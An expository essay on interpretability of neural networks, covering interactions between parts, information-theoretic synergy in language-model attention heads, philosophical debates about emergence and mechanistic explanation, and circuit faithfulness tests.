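These figures are for code prompts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The pattern resembles the one for steering. The random direction barely interacted with the code update, and a second code update interacted most. But adding two updates for the same task also pushes the model twice as far in much the same direction, so part of that last figure may arise because the model does not respond linearly as a single update is scaled up.

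The interactions depended as much on the prompts as on the tasks. On code prompts, the interaction between code and safety was 6 percentage points larger than the one between code and mathematics, but on mathematics prompts the two were almost equal. On a separate set of code prompts, the difference was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 points when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the instruction template they had used for fine-tuning, and rose to 12.5 points when they used a chat template that was not part of the fine-tuning.

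The ratio could have fallen to 0.3 without the interaction vanishing. A companion study found that prompts in the training format greatly increase the effect of each update alone. This enlarges the total change, which is the ratio's denominator, so the ratio shrinks even if the interaction does not. Tests of whether the models' code ran correctly gave results compatible with both no interaction and a moderate one.

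## Measuring synergy with information theory

Measuring the interaction between two parts requires running altered versions of the network. With information theory, researchers can look for synergy while the network runs as usual. They record the parts' activity on many inputs and calculate how well it predicts an outcome, first for each part separately and then for the parts together. Synergy is the information about the outcome that the parts provide together but none provides alone.

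AI researchers use the word "emergence" for attention heads that work together, for teams of AI agents, and for people and chatbots that jointly solve problems neither could solve alone. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that nobody can compare or dispute such claims without a shared criterion. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. Like Wimsatt's notion, this one concerns parts and wholes rather than the growth of models, but the two can disagree, even about a heap of stones.

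### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The calculation starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If an outcome Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount by which learning X reduces the entropy of Y. It is zero if X and Y are independent.

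Mutual information alone does not reveal whether two sources repeat or complement each other. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate the difference with two letters. If both contain the same message, they carry it redundantly. If one is in cipher and the other explains how to decrypt it, they carry it synergistically, because neither is any use alone. Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced a way to separate these cases, partial information decomposition, in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). For two sources, it divides the information about Y into a redundant part R, which either source provides, a part unique to each source, $U_1$ and $U_2$, and a synergistic part S:

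$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1$$

$$I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

These are three equations with four unknowns, so researchers need a further rule to fix one of them. A common choice, the minimum rule, sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two amounts that the sources provide separately:

$$R = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\ I(X_2;Y)\}$$

The synergy is then whatever the two sources together provide beyond what the more informative one provides alone.

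### A plain sum can be synergistic

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their exclusive-or (XOR) is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Either variable alone provides no information about the XOR, but together they determine it, so the 1 bit of information they provide about it is all synergy.

The AND of the two bits is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If $X_1$ is 0, the AND must be 0, and if $X_1$ is 1, the AND is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning $X_1$ therefore leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits, so each source provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The minimum rule counts these 0.311 bits as redundant, which leaves 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits of synergy.

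The sum $X_1 + X_2$ is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Learning either source leaves two equally likely totals, so each source provides 0.5 bits. The synergy is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit, as much as for XOR, even though the interaction between the two sources is zero, as in any plain sum.

| Outcome | Information from either source alone | Information from both | Synergy (minimum rule) | Interaction |
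|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.5 | +1 |
| OR | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| AND, if the two bits are always equal | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The same figures apply to a heap of two stones that each weigh 1 or 2 kg with equal probability. Someone who learns only whether the stones differ in mass learns nothing about the mass of either one, but does learn whether the total is 3 kg, which is one bit of information about the total. So the mass of a heap, although aggregative, can meet Riedl and Rosas's requirement for emergence.

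The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which the two bits are always equal. An observer can predict the AND from either bit and so finds no synergy, but an experimenter who changes one bit and leaves the other alone finds the full interaction of an AND gate. Synergy also cannot distinguish AND from OR, because OR is AND with the zeros and ones swapped, even though their interactions have opposite signs.

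Synergy is therefore different from a failure of linearity. Linearity fails when the effect of changing one part depends on the other part. Two parts are synergistic when, over the cases that actually occur, together they help predict the outcome in a way that neither does alone. Linearity matters to someone explaining how a network computes its output, while synergy matters to someone building a monitor that reads the network's activations, because a monitor that reads one part at a time would miss synergistic information.

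The measures differ because mutual information ignores the numerical values of the outcomes. If we relabel the totals 0, 1 and 2 as 0, 1 and 5, the interaction rises from 0 to 3 but the synergy is still 1 bit. Riedl and Rosas consider it an advantage that their criterion does not depend on how performance is scored. This is true only when a new scale keeps all the outcomes distinct, as when we replace probabilities with their logarithms. If a score merges outcomes, for example by counting only a total of 2 as correct, the sum becomes an AND gate and the synergy halves.

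Riedl and Rosas accept that an additive mechanism can produce synergy. In one study they discuss, people answered questions alone and with an AI model, and did better with the AI even on questions it could not solve by itself. Allowing the benefit of collaboration to vary with both the person and the difficulty of the question did not improve the study's predictions. They therefore describe the mechanism as additive at the level of underlying abilities, but still call the resulting information synergistic.

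In *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022) had already separated mechanisms from the statistical patterns they produce. They give the example of three tiny magnets that each tend to point the opposite way from the other two, which all three can't do at once. Suppose the magnets never all point the same way, and the other six arrangements are equally likely. Although the forces act only between pairs, the dependence among the three magnets is 0.415 bits, while the mutual information of the three pairs adds up to only 0.245 bits.

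### How much depends on the redundancy rule

The three equations imply that

$$S = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + R$$

so a rule that finds more redundancy also finds more synergy. For the plain sum, the synergy is 0.5 bits plus the redundancy. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) compares eight rules, which put the redundancy of the sum at 0, 0.189 or 0.5 bits. The amount of synergy therefore varies between 0.5 and 1 bit, but none of these rules removes it.

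For AND, researchers disagree about whether independent sources can be redundant. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) argues that they cannot, which reduces the synergy to 0.189 bits. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) replies that a mechanism can itself create redundancy. For example, either input bit of an AND gate can force the output to 0. Riedl and Rosas apply another rule to the same gate, based on how much one could disclose about the outcome without revealing either bit, and get 0.311 bits. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best.

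Riedl and Rosas note that the minimum rule is standard for normally distributed variables but may be unsuitable for other variables, where it can still serve as an upper limit on redundancy. By the equation above, it also gives an upper limit on synergy. They advise researchers to state which rule they use and check the result with a second one.

### A synergistic core in language models

The main application to the inside of language models is *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), which Rosas co-authored. The paper studies models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with attention heads as the parts, and DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, with its experts as the parts. The 60 prompts ranged from correcting "He go to school every day" to inventing a sport for Mars.

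Each model generated 100 tokens for each prompt. At every token, the team recorded the length of each head's output vector. For each pair of heads, they then measured how well the two lengths at one token predicted the two lengths at the next.

For this they used an extension of partial information decomposition from *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021). The extension sorts information by how the pair holds it now and one step later. There are four possibilities at each time, which gives 16 combinations. The team used two of them, information that is synergistic at both times and information that is redundant at both times.

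The team gave each head a synergy score and a redundancy score by averaging over all the pairs that included it. They then ranked the heads on each score and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. For example, if 100 heads are ranked from lowest to highest, a head that comes 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy gets 70.

Heads in the middle layers ranked most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers most redundant. The experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite followed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and formed gradually, so it does not come from the transformer design alone. The team compares the pattern to one in the human brain, where earlier work with the same method found more synergy in regions linked to complex thought than in those that handle the senses and movement.

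They then tested whether the synergistic heads matter. Switching off heads in order, starting with the most synergistic, changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order. They also added random noise to the weights of selected heads or experts and tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads, less when they chose heads at random, and least when they chose the most redundant heads.

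The last experiment trained only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. The effect size, Hedges' g, was about 1.4 relative to the random half and 5.0 relative to the redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three choices.

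Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results, with a correction for small samples. Here each average came from five training runs. A value of 5.0 means that the difference was large compared with the variation between runs, but accuracy may not have risen by much. If accuracy typically varied by only 0.2 percentage points between runs, a gain of about 1 point would produce a value that high.

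### What else could produce the ranking

The method compares heads only in pairs. A full decomposition has 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three and nearly 8 million for six, so testing large groups is impractical. But comparing pairs can miss synergy altogether. If an outcome depends on whether an odd number of three heads are active, and each is active half the time independently of the others, no pair provides any information about it. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that rankings based on pairs cannot detect such cases.

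Reducing each head to one number per token also discards most of what it writes. If a head writes (3, 4) for "Paris" and (−4, 3) for "Lyon", both vectors have length 5, so the measure would not distinguish them. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the use of size a simplification and suggest that future work consider the output's direction. They also left out the MLPs, which contain a large share of a transformer's parameters.

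A more serious problem is that two unrelated heads can appear synergistic. Suppose each head is active half the time and keeps its current state from one token to the next 89 per cent of the time. Each head's state then provides 0.5 bits about its own next state and nothing about the other's, so together they provide 1 bit about the pair's next state. Because the minimum rule compares only the amounts, it counts the two 0.5-bit contributions as the same information. This gives 0.5 bits of redundancy and no unique information, so the remaining 0.5 bits are counted as synergy. Liardi and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the synergistic-core study, describe the same weakness and say that one would expect mostly unique information in such a case.

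The extended decomposition has the same problem. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same framework, gives the formula for applying the minimum rule at both times. For the two unrelated heads, that formula gives 1 bit of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, so they would rank as highly synergistic. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe a slightly different rule, which takes the minimum separately for each outcome, but Riedl and Rosas report that the study used the minimum rule. Both rules give 0.5 bits of synergy in the simpler calculation above.

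The middle layers might therefore rank as synergistic because the activity of their heads changes slowly and independently, while heads near the input and output respond together to the current token. To test this, researchers could pair each head's activity on one prompt with another head's activity on a different prompt. Any synergy that remained could not come from cooperation between the heads. Riedl and Rosas recommend a comparison of this kind that shuffles blocks of the recorded activity. A comparison with untrained networks could not replace this test, because training may also change how steady each head's activity is.

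Shared input may also cause synergy, since all the heads respond to the same text. According to Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, variables that never act on one another can still show synergy if a shared environment influences them in a way that changes over time. However, group mechanisms did produce synergy in the simulated systems of *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024), although the amount of synergy did not simply follow the strength of the mechanisms. High synergy is therefore a reason to look for interaction between heads, but not a measurement of it.

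The ablation and noise tests are better evidence that high-ranking heads matter, but synergy may not be the reason. These heads are concentrated in the middle layers, and they may also write larger vectors or have fewer backup heads. Comparing them with other heads from the same layers, matched for output size, would help separate these explanations. The same control would be useful in the fine-tuning experiment, because training heads in the middle layers might work best regardless of which heads are chosen.

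Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues address the objection that other researchers have removed many middle layers with little loss. They reply that those studies used tasks that require little integration of information. This fits the finding that changes to the middle layers harm mathematics more than most other tasks. But the effect was large in their own ablation test, which used prompts that included grammar corrections and simple sums, so task difficulty is probably not the whole explanation.

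Neither test measured interaction, and a low synergy rank does not mean that heads interact weakly. Two heads that back each other up, as in an OR gate, may have redundant activity and still interact strongly.

The study also predicts the heads' own next activity, whereas Riedl and Rosas's criterion requires an outcome that matters for the task. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) uses such an outcome, the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. It measures how much information the image and the text provide about that answer in 26 models that accept both. Synergy made up a larger share of this information on a test of general visual reasoning than on one of medical knowledge, where the text alone provided more. In LLaVA-1.5, the synergy developed mainly while the model was learning to follow instructions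 about images.

The sources in that study are inputs rather than parts of the network. A researcher could instead use the outputs of two attention heads as the sources and keep the model's answer as the outcome. Removing the same heads separately and together would then show how often synergy and interaction coincide in a trained network.

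## Whether interaction makes explanation by parts incomplete

Trained networks contain many interactions between parts, and one might conclude from this that nobody could ever fully explain a network part by part. The argument has three steps:

1. An explanation by parts gives each part its own contribution to the behaviour.
2. When parts interact, the difference that one part makes depends on which others are present, so it has no single contribution.
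3. An explanation by parts therefore leaves something out.

In an AND gate, part A adds 1 to the output if B is present and nothing if B is absent, so A has no single contribution that holds in both cases.

### Why interacting causes have no separate shares

The classic defence of the second step comes from genetics. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (first published in 1974), Lewontin (2006) imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick makes no sense. Lewontin concludes that the causes of a single event have quantitative shares only if they act independently.

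Lewontin makes the same point about water, fertilizer and the height of a plant. Suppose the heights are as follows.

| | No fertilizer | Fertilizer |
|---|---|---|
| No extra water | 20 cm | 25 cm |
| Extra water | 30 cm | 50 cm |

Extra water adds 10 cm without fertilizer and 25 cm with it. Fertilizer adds 5 cm without extra water and 20 cm with it. Together they add 30 cm, but the two smaller effects sum to 15 cm and the two larger ones to 45 cm. The Shapley values, 17.5 cm for water and 12.5 cm for fertilizer, do sum to 30 cm, but extra water does not add 17.5 cm to any plant in the table.

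Biologists often avoid this problem by asking about variation in a population instead of the height of one plant. The usual tool is the analysis of variance, which splits an individual's deviation from the population average μ into several terms:

$$Y - \mu = (G - \mu) + (E - \mu) + GE + e$$

Here Y is the individual's measurement, G is the average for everyone with the same genes, and E is the average for everyone in the same environment. GE is the interaction between genes and environment, and e is whatever remains.

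Lewontin objects that the resulting shares depend on which genes and environments are common. Suppose one strain of a crop yields 12 kg per plot in the cold and 16 kg in the warm, while another yields 8 kg in the cold and 20 kg in the warm. Farmers plant the two strains equally often at each temperature. The table gives the share of the variance in yield that the analysis assigns to each source.

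| Plots that are cold | Strain | Temperature | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| 99% | 83% | 14% | 3% |

Each strain responds to temperature in the same way in every row. When half the plots are cold, strain seems not to matter, yet planting only the second strain would raise the variance from 20 to 36, because that strain is more sensitive to temperature. When 99 per cent of the plots are cold, the interaction looks negligible, although the strain that does better in the cold still does worse in the warm.

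Lewontin rejects the idea that a small measured interaction justifies treating causes as additive, because the measurement may cover only a narrow range of conditions. In one set of experiments on fruit flies, temperature affected larval survival differently across many strains, and the strains' survival curves often crossed.

Researchers who average an attention head's effect over a set of prompts face the same difficulty, since they must choose between ordinary text, prompts for a particular task and deliberately unusual inputs. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, discusses a similar choice in genetics, where an analysis could use a uniform distribution of genes and environments, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history produced.

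The philosopher Northcott extends Lewontin's critique of the analysis of variance but proposes a different measure of causal strength. Lewontin himself proposes to stop dividing up the credit and instead record the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The four crop yields form a small norm of reaction, from which anyone can work out all three rows of the table above. The reverse is not true, because very different norms of reaction can give the same shares.

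### Adding the organization

The second step of the argument therefore seems right, but the conclusion does not follow. If a part has no unique contribution, failing to state one is not a flaw in an explanation. A list of contributions does leave out how the parts depend on one another, but an explanation can include that too.

One could explain how the two men build the wall by saying that the first mixes sand, cement and water, and the second spreads the mixture between the bricks, where it hardens and holds them together. We can predict from this that the bricks would stay loose without the first man. The explanation isn't incomplete for lacking the percentage of the wall due to each man, because no such percentage exists.

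Similarly, for a neuron that computes relu(a + b − 1.5), a list of local contributions gives the wrong output when an input is missing. The formula, which describes the two inputs and how the neuron combines them, gives the right output in every case.

Mechanists have always meant this fuller kind of account, and they expect it to cover properties that are emergent in Wimsatt's sense, such as the rhythm of an electronic oscillator. Wimsatt also allows a reductive explanation to refer to several levels of organization. The explanation must go down far enough to include the specific parts that matter, and extend widely enough to cover everything relevant around them. For example, an explanation of how a cell switches on a group of genes has to describe the control sequence in the DNA, but not the atomic physics that makes molecules bind to it.

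Craver develops the idea of levels through the example of an animal learning its way around a maze. One component of this ability is the hippocampus, a brain region that forms a kind of map. It can do this partly because connections between its cells grow stronger with use, and they grow stronger partly because certain receptors open. At each level, the explanation describes how several components together do something that none does alone. Craver considers this sort of emergence common and no threat to mechanistic explanation.

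On this view, levels are also defined only relative to a particular behaviour. A cell in the hippocampus is a component of the animal's spatial memory, but it is not at a lower level than the kidney, because it plays no part in how the kidney works. An attention head may be a component of a model's ability to copy names without being a component of its ability to add. If so, there is no reason to expect one list of parts to explain everything a model does.

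The incompleteness argument counts against some common ways of presenting results, such as a ranking of attention heads by importance or a heat map of which words influenced an answer, but not against an explanation that also describes how the parts are organized. The mechanist's reply still assumes that researchers can find the parts, learn how they behave in the working network and describe their organization in a form that people can use. Any of these could prove impossible even if interaction alone does not make explanation by parts incomplete.

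### Too many interactions to describe

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, which have huge numbers of components with weak non-linear connections. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. They think researchers should study AI models from the top down as well.

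Their strongest argument is that a description short enough for a person to understand probably can't capture an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such a short description were enough, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model.

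This argument does not distinguish what a system stores from how it works. A printed telephone directory may contain a million numbers that nobody could compress into a paragraph, but we can explain how to find one by saying that the entries are in alphabetical order. Similarly, an explanation of how a language model recalls capital cities need not list the capitals.

The number of interactions is also a poor guide to how long an explanation must be. Suppose a unit outputs 1 if at least 50 of 100 parts are active, and 0 otherwise. By the formula for interactions among any number of parts, every set of 50 or more parts has a non-zero interaction, so there are about 7 × 10²⁹ interactions. Nobody could list them all, but one sentence can describe the unit completely because its output depends only on how many parts are active.

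Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a related reply. They agree that nobody can examine GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one by one, but say that researchers only need to find patterns, many of which recur. Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The researchers sorted the neurons in its first five layers into families by what they respond to, such as lines, colour contrasts or curves. They then traced the connections backwards from the neurons that detect curves, and found that neurons responding to simple edges and stripes feed others that detect lines and slight curves, which feed the curve detectors.

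To check this account, they showed the network natural photographs and artificial curves with different colours and fills. The neurons responded to curves, not just to a few familiar curved objects. One of the researchers then set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, using only what the team had learned, and it responded very similarly to the original. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm can be described in a few sentences.

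Curve detection is a small and unusually tidy part of what a network does. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a less encouraging study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, researchers at Google DeepMind found a group of components involved in one task, but the group performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Other parts of the model must also have been involved.

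Rare cases are the hardest to fit into a short explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that much of a model's complexity may exist to handle inputs that no simple rule covers, and that dangerous failures often occur on these inputs. An explanation that is right for 99 per cent of inputs could be a good summary and still be useless for predicting those failures.

However, a mechanism can sometimes explain an unusual failure. The image model CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if somebody stuck a label with the word "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook note that ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this problem, and that highlighting the label as the relevant part of the image would not explain why the model relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. These neurons make the mistake easy to explain, along with similar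 mistakes involving other labels. The example shows that studying mechanisms need not mean overlooking exceptions, though it doesn't show that anyone could anticipate every such failure.

### Describing the whole with fewer variables

When a system has too many parts to follow, scientists often replace them with a smaller number of coarse-grained variables. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from quantities such as pressure and total mass without knowing the position of any molecule. Krakauer and colleagues consider such coarse-graining the core of emergence. In their sense, a property is emergent if it belongs to a shorter description of the system that still predicts its behaviour, so that knowing the microscopic details adds little to the prediction.

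Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a top-down method called representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. They report that such methods have made models more honest, harder to attack, and able to forget dangerous knowledge. They also argue that because models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, studying how components are organized must reveal more than studying them in isolation.

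Mechanists can accept that last claim, since their reply adds organization to the list of contributions. The top-down method also uses parts, because a pattern of activity across many neurons is a direction in the network's activations, and many mechanistic researchers think of features the same way. The two sides disagree more about the size of the parts and how much one needs to know about their connections. Someone who strengthens a direction for honesty can change what a model does without knowing how earlier layers compute that direction or how later layers use it.

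The comparison with water is also limited because water molecules are alike, whereas the parts of a trained network differ. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of system. In the first, many simple, similar elements produce complex behaviour. Systems of the second kind, which include organisms, economies and language models, absorb structure from a complex environment. Because training adjusts each component of a language model individually, Krakauer and colleagues require anyone who claims emergence in such a model to describe both its coarse-grained properties and the local mechanisms that produce them.

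Removing one particular weight from Llama-7B leaves it unable to write meaningful text, whereas no single molecule has a comparable effect on the flow of a river. A description that averaged over the model's weights would miss that weight's effect. Coarse-grained variables might still predict much of the model's normal behaviour, but researchers would have to test which details they can safely ignore.

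Krakauer and colleagues also doubt that present evidence supports many claims of emergence in language models. They quote Anthropic's finding that the mechanisms behind even fairly simple responses are massively complex, and compare them to a Rube Goldberg machine, which performs a simple task by an absurdly complicated route. If that is typical, neither a simple list of parts nor a simple top-down theory would describe these models.

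### Parts that behave differently in the whole

An explanation can also fail if researchers study the parts in isolation but the parts behave differently together. Boogerd, Bruggeman and colleagues (2005), in *Emergence and Its Place in Nature*, examine this problem in living cells. They start from Broad's idea that nobody could deduce an emergent property from the parts alone, and distinguish two ways a property could be emergent in this sense.

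Boogerd and colleagues call a property vertically emergent if even complete knowledge of how the parts behave inside the system would not explain it. A property is horizontally emergent if that knowledge would explain it, but nobody could deduce how the parts behave inside the system from how they behave alone or in simpler systems. Boogerd and colleagues believe that cells contain only horizontal emergence, so every property of a cell still has a mechanistic explanation.

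Whether a property counts as emergent depends on what we may use to predict it. If we may use only facts about isolated parts, even the weight of a sand pile is emergent, because we would first have to learn that weights add. Almost nothing is emergent if we may use systems at least as complex as the original, because some of them already show the behavior we want to predict. Boogerd and colleagues therefore allow only simpler systems.

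Their main example is a chain of three enzymes that turns one substance into another through two intermediate substances. An experimenter can study half of the chain at a time by holding one intermediate substance constant. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be small deviations of the two substances from their normal amounts, and suppose that they change over time as follows:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + 2x_2 \qquad\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = 2x_1 - x_2$$

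If the experimenter holds either $x_1$ or $x_2$ at zero, any disturbance in the other dies away, so each half is stable on its own. But if both deviations start at 0.1 in the complete chain, each grows at a rate of −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, and the growth speeds up as the deviations get larger. The complete chain is unstable because each half disturbs the other more strongly than it corrects itself.

The equations also explain the instability, so it is no obstacle to explanation by parts and organization. The claim that nobody could have predicted it from simpler systems, even in principle, is harder to accept. A biochemist could measure how fast each enzyme works at every combination of concentrations, and then calculate what the whole chain would do. The models that Boogerd and colleagues describe are built in much this way, from properties that biochemists measure in test tubes. Boogerd and colleagues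 reply that copying the conditions inside the cell uses knowledge of the whole. That is true only if the biochemist tests just those conditions rather than the full range.

A formula gives an artificial neuron's output for every possible input, so its full range of behavior is known from the start. Larger parts are harder to characterize in practice, because researchers can test them on only a small sample of inputs. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, for example, do little until other heads are missing, and a relation head in Pythia-6.9B depends on what earlier heads have moved. Anyone who recorded these heads under one set of conditions could easily be wrong about what they do under another.

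The enzyme chain can become unstable only because each half affects the other. Boogerd and colleagues point out that two stable halves cannot produce an unstable whole if the influence runs in one direction. During a single pass through a transformer, earlier layers affect later ones but not the reverse, so instability cannot arise in this way. It may arise when a model writes a long answer, because each token the model produces becomes part of its next input. Testing a model one token at a time could then miss behaviour that develops over hundreds of tokens.

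Neuroscientists learn a great deal from thin slices of brain tissue and cells in a dish, but Craver warns that a part may do things in a living animal that it never does in such a preparation. So they also need to study the part in its normal setting. This is much easier in an artificial network than in a brain. Kästner and Crook observe that researchers have complete knowledge of a network's architecture, training data and connection strengths, and can carry out any intervention they like with perfect precision, which no biologist can do with a brain.

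### Parts that nobody can pick out

A mechanistic explanation usually breaks an ability down into simpler functions (decomposition) and assigns each function to some part of the system (localization). The philosophers Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero have argued that some explanations in systems neuroscience do neither. They think that in a strongly non-linear system, the dynamics or the overall pattern of connections may explain a behaviour even though no particular component is responsible for any particular step.

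A mechanist could reply that a pattern of connections is itself a fact about how the parts are organized, but this helps little if nobody can say what the connected parts do. The problem would arise in a network where every part contributed to every function, however one divided the network. Non-linearity alone does not create this problem, since enzyme chains and ReLU neurons are non-linear and have parts with clear roles.

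Explanation by parts may be incomplete for trained networks. Like Levins's evolved systems, they develop as a whole, so their functions may not follow the divisions in the design. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a case in which researchers thought they had found what a neuron in BERT responds to, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of texts. They also note that Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results. In one test, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott call it an assumption that AI reasoning consists of specific processes people could grasp.

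These failures show that some tools pick out poor parts, not that no good parts exist. Researchers found the curve-detector circuit even though nobody designed it and no boundary in the wiring marks it. Cammarata's preliminary estimate that about 90 per cent of one language model's neurons have one main function also suggests that good parts exist. Kästner and Crook add that researchers may not yet have the right concepts, and that inventing concepts for unfamiliar systems is a normal part of science. They advise combining several kinds of evidence, as the curve-detector study did, because a striking picture of what a neuron responds to can mislead.

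It may also be a mistake to look for one correct set of parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out that biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any level as the only real one. When a larger autoencoder splits one feature into several, researchers often see this as a failure to find the network's true features. On this pluralist view, both sets may be useful, and researchers should judge each by how well it helps them understand, predict and change the network's behaviour.

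The paper uses the same pluralism to answer the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. A mechanistic explanation can begin with large components and need not treat smaller ones as more important, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's top-down research could count as the study of mechanisms at a higher level. Wimsatt likewise expects that evolved systems may need several complementary decompositions. Kästner and Crook seek what they call "holistic" understanding, and see no conflict between this and methods that take a system apart.

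Pluralism helps when there are several useful ways to divide a network, but not when there are none. In that case, the weights and wiring would still be a complete account in one sense, because they determine every output. A computer could use them to predict what the network does by running it, but a person who read them would not understand the network. The explanation by parts would then be unusable rather than incomplete, as the original argument claims it is. This would be a more serious problem for someone trying to decide whether a model is safe. Nobody has shown that a trained language model is like this throughout, or decomposed one thoroughly enough to rule it out.

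### Whether Wimsatt's emergence is too common to be useful

A critic could accept all this and still object to calling every interacting system emergent. Boogerd and colleagues raise this objection to what they call weak emergence. A property is weakly emergent if it depends on a system's parts and their arrangement but none of the parts has it. They argue that so many properties qualify that the notion is too weak to be useful. Wimsatt's definition differs in detail but is open to the same objection, since he thinks nearly every property fails at least one of the four conditions.

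Krakauer and colleagues' stricter definition of emergence also includes properties that Wimsatt's excludes. They call the coarse-grained variables that describe a fluid emergent, and they count total mass among these, though mass is Wimsatt's standard example of a property that is not emergent. Conversely, a system of interacting parts with no shorter description would be emergent for Wimsatt but not for them. Someone explaining a neural network needs to know both whether the details can be ignored, which is Krakauer and colleagues' criterion, and whether the arrangement of the parts matters, which is Wimsatt's.

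Wimsatt himself defends the conditions mainly as tools. He describes failures of aggregativity as a way to detect organization, and thinks the conditions can help researchers draw good boundaries around parts. He attaches little importance to the final verdict on whether a property is aggregative, which often comes with many qualifications.

Researchers can use a failed condition for aggregativity to find what an explanation still lacks. If swapping two layers does great damage, the explanation must include their order. If swapping single layers does damage but swapping blocks of four does not, the blocks may be better parts than the layers. If removing one weight destroys the model's ability to write, the explanation must include that weight. A negative interaction between two heads suggests that one can replace the other, and a positive interaction suggests that one uses the other's output,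 although the choice of scale and baseline can also produce either sign.

The size of the failure matters just as much. Wimsatt compares additive models to a straight-line approximation of a curve, which can be very accurate near one point and badly wrong further away. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B are both emergent by his definition. In Su and colleagues' experiments, however, a list of separate contributions was a reasonable guide to small changes in Llama but a poor guide to large changes in Qwen.

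## Checking an explanation by parts against the whole network

An explanation can describe a network's parts and how they are organized but still leave out an interaction that matters. To find such omissions, researchers alter the network and compare the result with what the explanation implies.

Many explanations identify a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that supposedly produces a behaviour. Researchers call a circuit faithful if it still produces the behaviour when they ablate everything else. But a faithful circuit can omit parts that the network uses.

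### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the network

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. On their prompts, the intact model scored the correct name an average of 3.56 logits above the other name. To run the circuit alone, they replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The average gap between the two names changed by 0.46 logits, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

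Faithfulness alone doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Suppose a model contains two identical chains of heads, and either chain alone produces the model's full lead of 4. A circuit with only the first chain is perfectly faithful, yet it leaves out half of what the model uses. Removing the first chain from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission. The circuit's lead falls to 0, while the model's stays at 4 because the second chain still works.

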